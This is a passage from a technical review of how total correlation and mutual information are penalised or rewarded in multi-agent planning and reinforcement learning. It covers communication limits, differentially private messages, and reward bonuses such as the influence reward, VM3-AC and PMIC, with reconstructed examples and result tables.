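Soudijani and Dimitrova compute the policies in two stages. A linear program finds the highest success rate possible with full communication. A larger, nonlinear program then searches the joint policies that reach this rate for the one with the lowest cost, together with a matching communication policy. Like Karabag and colleagues' method, the program minimises an upper bound on the exact quantity, but it doesn't reduce success to gain independence unless the designer lowers the required success rate.

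### The three-robot intersection

Total correlation and the cost can favour different plans, as in the intersection example from the section on three or more agents. Minimising total correlation selects the plan with the lower total correlation, 0.591, even though it breaks the limit of two communicating robots. The cost selects the plan with a total correlation of 0.693, which respects the limit.

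The paper gives no unit for these values, but they appear to be in nats, because 0.693 is ln 2, the total correlation in nats of two robots that must coordinate on one fair coin flip. The transition probabilities in the paper's appendix support this inference and are detailed enough to reconstruct both plans.

In the plan with 0.693 nats, robot 1 goes north and lands in one of two cells, each with probability ½. Robot 2 follows and takes the other cell, while robot 3 can act independently of both.

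In the plan with 0.591 nats, robot 1 enters the middle of the intersection. Meanwhile, robot 2 lands in the western cell with probability 0.2 and in a southern cell with probability 0.8. Robot 3 lands in the eastern cell with probability 0.8 and in a different southern cell with probability 0.2. Robot 1 must then leave without hitting either robot. The southern exit leads to a random cell, so it is safe only when neither teammate is in the south.

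| Robot 2 | Robot 3 | Probability | Safe exits for robot 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| West | East | 0.16 | South |
| West | South | 0.04 | East |
| South | East | 0.64 | West |
| South | South | 0.16 | West or east |

If robot 1 goes west whenever it can, it takes the western, southern and eastern exits with probabilities 0.80, 0.16 and 0.04. This choice has an entropy of 0.600 nats. The teammates' positions determine it completely, so the total correlation is also 0.600 nats. The total correlation falls to its minimum of 0.5918 nats if robot 1 goes east in one in 17 cases where the western and eastern exits are both free. This agrees with the published 0.591.

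The total is low because robot 1 nearly always goes west. But robot 1 needs both teammates' locations to recognise the exceptions, and a single channel can't provide both.

The next table compares costs (in nats) and success rates using the reconstructed plans, assuming that the regions provide no information.

| Working channel | Northern plan: cost | Northern plan: success | Southern plan: cost | Southern plan: success |
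|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.693 | 50% | 0.592 | 71% |
| Robots 1 and 3 | 0.693 | 50% | 0.476 | 75% |
| Robots 1 and 2 | 0 | 100% | 0.115 | 96% |

The southern plan is better if all communication fails, as its lower total correlation suggests, but the northern plan is better if robots 1 and 2 can communicate, as its lower cost suggests. A designer therefore has to decide which kind of failure to prepare for before choosing a measure.

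### A channel that changes hands

Soudijani and Dimitrova tested four scenarios, all with three robots and one permitted pair at a time.

| Scenario | Best success with full communication | Zero cost at that rate? | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation on a 4 × 3 grid | 0.99 | Yes | Up to three hours |
| Intersection | 1 | Yes | One hour |
| Hallway | 1 | Yes | A few minutes |
| Crowded 3 × 3 grid | 0.958 | No, only at a target of 0.92 | One hour |

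In the navigation scenario, several joint policies reach a success rate of 0.99, but some send robots 1 and 2 into robot 3's part of the grid, where all three would have to communicate. The program returned one in which only robots 1 and 2 ever need to communicate.

In the hallway, two different pairs of robots need to communicate. Robot 1 has to get past robot 2, which is in one of two cells with equal probability, and then past robot 3, which is also in one of two cells. The published policy steers robot 1 around each of them in turn, so the total correlation is 2 bits, or 1.386 nats. Connecting any fixed pair would leave at least 1 bit uncovered. The communication policy connects robots 1 and 2 at first, then switches to robots 1 and 3 once robot 1 enters the next region, which leaves no correlation uncovered.

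On the crowded grid, moves often go astray and the only public information is each robot's row. Soudijani and Dimitrova report that no pair of policies combines the best success rate with zero cost, but they give no proof, and their solver, SNOPT, searches only for local optima. They did find a zero-cost pair with a target success rate of 0.92. Choosing that pair lowers the success rate under unrestricted communication by 3.8 percentage points, but guarantees that restricting communication won't lower it further. The bound would guarantee more than 0.92 to a policy that succeeds in 95.8% of runs only if that policy's cost were below 0.0014 nats.

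The method has several limits besides the size of the problems it can handle. K is the same throughout an episode, though Soudijani and Dimitrova say the model can be extended to let it vary. The designer has to supply the regions, and finer regions make the computation slower. The communication policy has no memory, so it can react only to the current regions. If the whole hallway were a single region, the robots could switch pairs at the right time only with a policy that had memory, such as one that counted steps. The model also assumes that every message the robots are allowed to send arrives promptly and is correct.

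### Deliberately inaccurate messages

Agents can make their messages inaccurate on purpose. Chen and colleagues give the example of two taxi drivers who have to share their locations so that each can pick up the nearest passenger, but don't want to reveal where they are. Each driver therefore randomises their location before sending it.

Differential privacy is a standard way to define how much such messages may reveal. It compares any two possible trajectories of one agent that differ in at most k steps, while its teammates' trajectories stay the same. The agent's reports are differentially private if, for every such pair, the probability of any set of reported trajectories under one is at most e^ε times its probability under the other. At ε = 1, a report that has a 1% chance under one trajectory can have at most a 2.7% chance under the other, so an eavesdropper learns little about which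 one is real. A smaller ε means stronger privacy, and typical values range from 0.01 to 10.

In Chen and colleagues' method, the agent reports one state per step, and each must be reachable in one move from the state it reported before. Let ρ be the number of reachable states. If the true state is among them, the agent reports it with probability

τ = 1 / [1 + (ρ − 1) exp(−ε/k)],

and otherwise picks one of the other reachable states at random. On a grid where a robot can stay put or move in four directions, ρ is 5. With ε = 1 and k = 3, the robot reports its true cell only 26% of the time, compared with 20% for a random pick. With ε = 10, the figure is 88%.

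Errors also accumulate. Once the reported path has drifted so far that the true cell cannot be reached in one move, the robot reports a random reachable cell until the two paths meet again. At ε = 1, the reported path is therefore close to a random walk.

The privacy guarantee requires that if agent 1 uses agent 2's reports, agent 2 does not use agent 1's, directly or through other agents. Otherwise, an agent's false reports could influence its teammates and, through them, its own later movements, which would then reveal more about its real path. Each agent also draws its actions independently, without shared randomness, so total correlation can come only from agents reacting to each other's states.

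### What total correlation adds to the privacy bound

Chen and colleagues prove a lower bound on the success rate w with private messages. For N agents and an average episode length of ℓ steps, it is

w ≥ v − √(1 − exp(−C) × τ^(Nℓ)),

where v is the success rate with truthful messages and τ is calculated for the largest ρ. The printed version omits the minus sign that turns the bracket in τ into a probability, but the supplementary proof by Chen and colleagues requires it.

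The factor τ^(Nℓ) is a cautious estimate of the chance that every report in an episode is true. For two robots and 20 steps, it is below 10⁻²³ at ε = 1 and only 0.005 at ε = 10. At both values of ε, the bound guarantees almost nothing, whatever the total correlation.

Total correlation also has a weaker role here than when communication fails. The proof first limits the KL divergence without using C, then adds C, which is harmless because C is never negative. The supplement even derives a tighter bound without it:

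w ≥ v − 1 + τ^(Nℓ).

Chen and colleagues still prefer to minimise total correlation, because agents that hardly depend on their teammates should hardly suffer from false reports.

This is a reasonable rule of thumb, but it has exceptions. Suppose the first robot crosses a junction at step 5 in every run, and the second waits until it sees that the first has crossed. Nothing varies, so their total correlation is zero. With imaginary play, the second robot simulates the first correctly and still waits. But if a false report places the first robot beyond the junction at step 3, the second sets off too early and they may collide. Low total correlation therefore protects a team whose agents simulate their teammates well, but it isn't enough by itself when agents believe every message they receive.

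The agents can't use imaginary play in this setting, even though it would reveal nothing. It requires each agent to know how its teammates move, and that information is private too.

### The experiments with private messages

Chen and colleagues repeated the valley task with ε = 1 and k = 3 and estimated success rates from 1,000 simulated runs. The first robot used the second's reports, but the second did not use the first's.

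The baseline policy, which ignores total correlation, succeeded in 98% of runs with truthful messages and 10% with private ones, a loss of 88 percentage points. The minimum-dependency policy lost 6% and still succeeded in 94% of runs. Chen and colleagues had reported losses of 86% and 3% for the two policies in a January 2023 preprint.

The minimum-dependency policy's success rate stayed high at every privacy level up to ε = 10, while the baseline's fell sharply under moderate to strong privacy. As when communication fails, the baseline does worse because its robots share a valley and have to track each other.

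False messages seem to do more damage than missing ones. In the test by Karabag and colleagues, the baseline succeeded in 82% of runs with no communication, compared with 10% here. The baselines differ because Chen and colleagues had to remove one direction of dependence from theirs. Still, a large difference makes sense, because a robot in imaginary play simulates a teammate heading for its real destination, while a robot that trusts private reports reacts to something close to a random walk.

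Chen and colleagues also recorded success under privacy as their program gradually improved the policy. Success rose as total correlation fell from about 5 to 2.5, which they take as strong support for penalising total correlation. The evidence is suggestive, but the policies all come from a single optimisation that also rewards success and short episodes, so other changes may explain part of the improvement.

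The task with four servers, where each server could use reports only from the servers before it in a fixed order, gave similar results. The minimum-dependency policy succeeded in more than 97% of runs from the starting configurations tested, even at ε = 0.1, while the baseline typically succeeded in less than half. The minimum-dependency policy probably benefited from its much shorter episodes, which contain far fewer false reports.

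### Later work on noisy messages

Chiu and Hale (2026), in *The Cost of Differential Privacy in Linear-Quadratic Dynamic Games*, study agents whose aims may differ. To protect their privacy, the agents send noisy data about their states and targets to a cloud computer, which calculates their strategies. Chiu and Hale prove that the noise always makes performance worse if the agents' aims are sufficiently aligned, so a team with a common goal should expect privacy to reduce its performance in such a system. If the aims conflict enough, the noise can leave an agent better off than it would be without privacy.

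Adding noise to protect privacy may not always be necessary. *To What Extent Can Inherent Communication Noise Guarantee Privacy* (2026) models the disturbances that already affect radio messages between moving agents, such as receiver noise and signal loss over distance. Under suitable conditions, these disturbances alone provide differential privacy for as long as the system runs. However, the guarantee covers weighting ratios used in the agents' control scheme, so it doesn't replace Chen and colleagues' protection of whole trajectories.

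Agents can also learn to cope with unreliable channels. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication-Constrained Priors* (Yang, Yang et al., 2025) uses estimates of mutual information to separate how lossy messages and intact messages influence agents' decisions, and includes the result in the team's reward during training.

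## Rewarding dependence between agents during training

Karabag and colleagues penalise total correlation so that a team can cope without communication. Many researchers in multi-agent reinforcement learning do the opposite and add a measure of dependence to the reward. In reinforcement learning, agents improve their policies by trial and error to collect more reward. Teams often learn through "centralised training with decentralised execution", in which the learning program can use every agent's observations and actions during training, but each agent afterwards acts only on its own observations.

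Researchers usually reward dependence because the task's own reward comes too rarely to learn from. Suppose two robots earn a reward only if both push a box in the same step, and each untrained robot pushes in 10% of steps. They push together in 1% of steps if they explore independently, but in 10% if their pushes always coincide, even though neither robot pushes more often. A bonus for mutual information can therefore lead a team to try joint actions that it would otherwise seldom try.

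### The influence reward

Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which appeared at a conference in 2019, proposed rewarding an agent for changing what other agents do. In the basic version, agent k acts first, and agent j sees that action before choosing its own. The learning program then calculates k's bonus in four steps:

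1. Record the probabilities of j's possible actions, given what k did.
2. Replace k's action with others it could have taken, and compute j's probabilities for each.
3. Average these probabilities, weighted by how likely k was to take each action. This gives the policy j would follow if it ignored k.
4. Compute the KL divergence of the probabilities in step 1 from the average in step 3.

If z stands for everything else that j observes and remembers, the bonus is

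D(p(aⱼ|aₖ,z) ‖ p(aⱼ|z)),

added up over all the agents that k can influence. Averaged over k's actions, each term equals the mutual information I(Aₖ;Aⱼ|z).

The bonus in a single step can be far from this average. If robot 1 goes in 10% of steps and robot 2 always copies it, robot 1 receives 3.32 bits when it goes and 0.152 bits when it waits, for an average of 0.469 bits. Jaques and colleagues expect this variation to help learning, because the agent can tell which of its actions had an effect.

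They tested the bonus in two five-agent games where each agent earns a point for every apple it collects. In Cleanup, apples grow only if some agents clean a river instead of harvesting. In Harvest, apples grow back more slowly when few are left nearby. The table shows the group's total reward. A3C is a standard learning algorithm, and "inequity aversion" is an earlier method that penalises agents when their rewards differ too much from those of the group.

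| Method | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| A3C | 89 | 485 |
| Inequity aversion | 275 | 750 |
| Influence through actions | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence through a learned model of the others | 392 | 588 |

In the last version, each agent learns to predict its teammates' next actions and estimates its influence from those predictions. It doesn't need access to their policies, and any agent can influence any other at the next time step.

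All three versions beat A3C, but none beat inequity aversion in both games. Each score comes from the best settings found in a search, run with five random seeds. For Harvest, Jaques and colleagues left out seeds in which one agent never learned to collect apples, because having fewer harvesters inflates the group's total. The bonus itself seems to matter, since agents that could see each other's actions but received no bonus collected less.

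One Cleanup run shows how influence can help. The influencing agent moved only when it was heading for an apple. A teammate that couldn't see the apples could therefore learn from those movements whether any had appeared.

Jaques and colleagues concede that an agent may also influence another uncooperatively, for example by getting in its way. Messages reduce this risk because listeners learn only from the task's reward and can ignore messages that don't help them. Across 100 training settings, agents that responded more to messages also received more reward, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest.

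### The maximum mutual information framework

The influence reward covers an agent's effect on teammates that act after it. Wolves that surround their prey have to move at the same time, so Kim, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *A Maximum Mutual Information Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded dependence between simultaneous actions. Their agents maximise the expected value of

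Σₜ γᵗ [rₜ + α Σ I(Aᵢ;Aⱼ|sₜ)],

where the inner sum covers all pairs of agents. Here rₜ is the task's reward at step t, γ reduces the weight of later rewards, and α sets the size of the bonus.

If each agent drew its action independently, this bonus would be zero in every state, so Kim and colleagues feed a shared random variable Z into every policy, which lets the actions depend on each other.

The program also needs to know how well one agent's action predicts another's. It trains a predictor q for this purpose and uses the identity

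I(Aᵢ;Aⱼ|s) = H(Aⱼ|s) + E[log q(aⱼ|aᵢ,s)] + E[D(p(aⱼ|aᵢ,s) ‖ q(aⱼ|aᵢ,s))].

The last term, the predictor's error, is never negative, so leaving it out gives a lower bound on the mutual information. Raising this bound makes each agent's actions more varied but easier to predict from its teammates' actions.

The algorithm, VM3-AC, takes a shortcut that changes the agents' reward. It computes the entropy of an action given Z, but H(Aⱼ|s) should include the uncertainty that comes from Z. Suppose two robots both follow a shared coin flip, which plays the part of Z. Once the coin has landed, neither action is uncertain, so the computed entropy is zero instead of 1 bit. The prediction term is also zero, because each action determines the other. The robots therefore receive no bonus, just as with a fixed assignment, although their mutual information is 1 bit.

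Two agents can never earn a positive combined bonus this way, because Z predicts each agent's action at least as well as the other agent's action does. The 2023 version, *A Variational Approach to Mutual Information-Based Coordination for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, acknowledges an approximation error and reports that the shortcut works well. The algorithm's gains may therefore come from better exploration and more predictable agents rather than from higher mutual information.

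The 2023 version tested VM3-AC on simulated walking robots, predators chasing prey, treasure collection and navigation, with seven random seeds. VM3-AC earned more reward than four baselines, including the influence reward with a learned model of the other agents. Its lead was especially large for the walking robots and for four predators that had to split into pairs. It also did better than five other algorithms on three maps of the combat game StarCraft II, where rewards were sparse.

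After training, agents can share Z only if they communicate or use synchronised random number generators. The researchers therefore also tried fixing Z at its average value, which makes the agents' actions independent given the state. The table shows the reward in the predator task.

| Predators | Random Z, shared | Z fixed at its average |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 413 | 409 |
| 3 | 734 | 743 |
| 4 | 1,123 | 1,147 |

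Removing the shared randomness made almost no difference, so the trained predators didn't need the dependence that the bonus was meant to encourage. This fits Zolfimoselo and colleagues' result that separate draws don't lower the best achievable reward if every agent sees the whole state and history.

### When strong dependence is bad behaviour

Li, Tang and colleagues (2022) showed in *PMIC* that rewarding mutual information can hinder a team. In their game, Wildlife Rescue, two agents catch animals and receive the same reward. The table gives the reward for each combination of catches.

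| | Tiger | Deer | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| Deer | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| Cat | 0 | 6 | 5 |

The agents score highest if both rescue the tiger, but they lose 30 points if only one of them switches from the deer to the tiger. Over ten random seeds, two methods that maximise mutual information, one of them using VM3-AC's objective, were more likely than PMIC to settle on a lower-scoring animal. By those methods' measures, the agents' behaviours could be more dependent when they rescued the deer or the cat than when they rescued the tiger.

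The bonus can also make a worse policy optimal. Suppose, as a simplification, that the agents always catch the same animal and choose between the tiger and the deer with a shared biased coin. Their mutual information is then the entropy of the coin. If they always choose the tiger, they earn 11 points and no bonus. With a bonus of 2 points per nat, their total is highest when the coin selects the deer in 12% of episodes. The task reward falls to 10.52, but the bonus of 0.73 raises the total to 11.25. A smaller bonus moves the optimum less, but with any positive bonus, always choosing the tiger is no longer optimal.

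PMIC, short for Progressive Mutual Information Collaboration, uses a different quantity: the mutual information between the global state S and the joint action U,

I(S;U) = H(U) − H(U|S).

This is high when the team acts differently in different states but predictably in each one. Li and colleagues describe it as a measure of collaboration, but it doesn't measure dependence between agents. If the agents choose separately given the state, it equals

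I(A₁;S) + … + I(Aₙ;S) − C(A₁;…;Aₙ).

When the agents' individual responses to the state are held fixed, more dependence in the pooled actions therefore lowers the score. Suppose two traffic lights change independently. If two robots each obey a different light, the score is 2 bits and the total correlation is zero. If both obey the same light, the score and the total correlation are each 1 bit.

PMIC also distinguishes between good and poor episodes:

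1. The program keeps a store of good episodes and a store of poor ones. A new episode counts as good if its reward is above both the recent average and the lowest reward in the good store.
2. One neural network estimates a lower bound on I(S;U) from the good episodes, using a variant of MINE. Another estimates an upper bound from the poor ones.
3. At each step, the agents earn α times the first estimate minus β times the second, in addition to the task's reward.

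The estimates are high for behaviour that resembles the episodes in the corresponding store, so the agents learn to imitate good episodes and avoid poor ones. Li and colleagues checked this by training the first network only on episodes in which both agents caught the tiger. New agents given its estimates as a bonus quickly learned to do the same. When the training episodes showed both agents catching the cat instead, the new agents learned to do that. In another test, penalising mutual information helped a team stuck on an inferior animal to find better ones.

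PMIC also outperformed the other methods tested in simulated games with up to 24 predators and in two robot-control tasks, with ten random seeds each. Adding it to RODE, a leading StarCraft algorithm at the time, improved results on six maps. In a robot task with six agents, 1,000 steps took 31 seconds with PMIC, 24 seconds with the underlying algorithm alone and 183 seconds with VM3-AC.

The weights α and β need careful tuning because, Li and colleagues warn, they strongly affect performance. The chosen values ranged from 0.0001 to 0.1 depending on the task. Li and colleagues also found that simply maximising mutual information made the underlying algorithm worse when the task's reward was sparse, because the bonus outweighed that reward and quickly led the agents into inferior behaviour. Sparse rewards are the main reason for using such a bonus, so this is a serious problem for the approach.

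### Teams of three or more

None of these methods rewards the total correlation of the team's actions. The table compares what each method rewards, in bits, for three robots that copy one coin and for the parity team, in which no pair shows any dependence. It uses exact mutual information instead of VM3-AC's shortcut.

| Method | Quantity | Copies | Parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence reward of robot 1, as printed | Sum over robot 1's pairs | 2 | 0 |
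| Maximum mutual information | Sum over all pairs | 3 | 0 |
| PMIC, if the state doesn't show the coins | Whole team's action and the state | 0 | 0 |
| PMIC, if the state shows the coins | Whole team's action and the state | 1 | 2 |
| Total correlation, for comparison | Whole team | 2 | 1 |

If a task rewards only the parity pattern, a bonus equal to the sum of pairwise mutual information favors the wrong behavior. It gives the correct pattern nothing and gives 3 bits to agents that copy one another, even though they break the parity rule half the time. The same bonus works poorly when exactly one of three robots should go, because a team that does this earns only 0.755 bits, compared with 3 for copying.

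The influence reward can detect parity if the programmer keeps the other robots' actions fixed. Changing robot 1's action then reverses robot 3's, and robot 1 earns a reward of 1 bit. The printed formula leaves out robot 2's action, so robot 1 appears to have no effect on robot 3. But Jaques and colleagues define a counterfactual as changing one action while everything else stays the same, and their learned model takes all the agents' last actions as input.

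To reward total correlation itself, a designer could use the chain rule and train a predictor for each agent that predicts its action from the actions of all the agents before it. The parity team would then receive a reward of 1 bit.

### Total correlation within one agent's trajectory

*Maximum Total Correlation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) rewards dependence within a single agent's behaviour, not between agents. The reward is the total correlation among the successive actions and internal state representations in the agent's trajectories. It is meant to produce simple, regular behaviour, such as a steady gait, which should withstand disturbances better.

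Agents in a team can each have high total correlation among their own actions without depending on each other. For example, if two robots each toss a separate fair coin at the start and repeat the resulting action for ten steps, each robot's sequence of actions has a total correlation of 9 bits, but the mutual information between the two sequences is zero.

You et al. tested their method on eight simulated movement tasks with 20 random seeds. It clearly outperformed soft actor-critic, the standard algorithm it builds on, in five of them. The method scored 933 to soft actor-critic's 683 with a hopping robot that had to stand, and 944 to 738 with a four-legged walker. The two were nearly equal, at 983 and 985, with a walker that only had to stand. On average across the tasks, the method also did better than the others it was compared with when the researchers added noise to the observations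 or actions, or slightly changed the robots' mass.

The program maximises a lower bound that is never positive, so You and colleagues call the bound useless as an estimate of total correlation. The bound is highest when the agent's past predicts each step as well as its current policy does. A robot that always repeats one fixed sequence reaches this maximum, although its total correlation is zero. Like VM3-AC, the program rewards predictability more directly than dependence.

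### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use mutual information as a reward bonus. *Topology Enhanced MARL for Multi-Agent Cooperative Decision-Making of CAVs* (2025), on connected self-driving cars, rewards pairs of vehicles when one vehicle's behaviour helps predict the other's future surroundings. *R3DM* (2025) rewards mutual information between an agent's role and its own future trajectory to encourage diversity, for example so that drones spread out over two fires.

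Other methods reward agents for their effect on the environment instead of on each other's actions. In *Focusing Influence Mechanism for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Park, Lee and Han (2025) use a bonus that favours changes the agents cause together, especially in parts of the environment that have changed little so far. In one test, two agents must push one of two boxes to a wall, and a box hardly moves unless both push it. Agents trained with the bonus solved the task, while agents trained with an ordinary algorithm or any of three other exploration methods failed. The comparison didn't include a bonus for mutual information between actions, so it doesn't show which kind of bonus is better. *Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise rewards an agent for changing the parts of the state that respond directly to its actions.

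Influence rewards often miss delayed effects and can reward harmful ones. *MAGIC* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses both problems. It replaces one agent's action, keeps its teammates' actions in that step fixed, and uses a learned model to predict how the teammates' future states would change over several steps. The agent's bonus is large only if the team's expected task reward also improved at that step. Because the teammates' actions are fixed only in the first step, this comparison can detect parity if robot 3 reacts one step later.

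Yu and colleagues also compared PMIC with MAPPO, a standard algorithm that has no bonus for dependence. The table shows the percentage of games won on four StarCraft maps, with five random seeds.

| Map | MAPPO | PMIC |
|---|---|---|
| 3s5z | 94.1 | 89.3 |
| 5m_vs_6m | 90.5 | 83.7 |
| corridor | 54.8 | 61.2 |
| 6h_vs_8z | 71.2 | 65.8 |

PMIC helped on only one of these maps. Yu and colleagues were promoting a rival method and used a different underlying algorithm from Li and colleagues, so the result doesn't refute the earlier gains, but it shows that they may not carry over. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph-Form Guided Exploration* (2026) contains a related criticism, that methods based on mutual information often use bonuses that are hard to tune or focus on short-term novelty.

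*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) points out that an agent receives the influence reward whether or not its influence benefits anyone. In the paper's approach, each agent maximises control over its own future and treats the others as interference. A designer can instead have an agent maximise a teammate's control, which produces altruistic behaviour.

Two other papers let agents depend on each other at execution instead of rewarding dependence in training. *Action-Graph Policies* lets agents consider each other's possible actions when choosing their own. In one of its tasks, only the agents with the highest signals should act, and the team loses points if agents with similar signals fail to coordinate. The method succeeded about 96% of the time, and tests with the links between agents removed confirmed that the method needs those links.

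Lee, Sathish and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that training alone can't keep a team coordinated when its goals or surroundings change. They propose a coordinator that sees the state of the whole team and occasionally sends each agent a goal or role. Woojun Kim, a co-author, was also the first author of the maximum mutual information papers, which used a shared signal mainly to improve training. The coordinator's signal instead gives the agents information about conditions they can't see. Lee and colleagues consider ordinary decentralised execution sufficient when agents depend little on each other or conditions stay the same.

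### When to want more dependence and when less

The two aims conflict directly for the valley robots from the earlier sections. With a weight of 0.4 per nat, a shared coin scores 1.277 if the designer rewards dependence and 0.723 if the designer penalises it. A fixed assignment scores 1 in both cases.

Dependence is most useful early in training, if success requires a joint action that agents exploring independently seldom find. A shared random input can help the team find such actions. The results for PMIC suggest keeping the bonus for dependence small relative to the task's reward, and lowering or reversing it if the team settles into mediocre behavior. Training the same team without the bonus is also worthwhile, since the bonus may make the team perform worse.

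In a trained team, dependence is valuable when one agent knows something its teammates need, such as where the apples are or that it has slipped. When teammates respond usefully to that information, the agents' trajectories become dependent, so penalising all dependence would discourage useful responses. In that case, the designer should reward useful messages or provide a reliable communication channel, and accept the resulting dependence.

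A minimum-dependency policy is better when a fixed convention works equally well, especially if communication may fail or messages may be inaccurate. A designer can still reward dependence during training and then remove the shared signal, as in the predator test. If the task reward stays the same, the team doesn't need the signal. If the reward falls, the designer can keep the signal or continue training without it.
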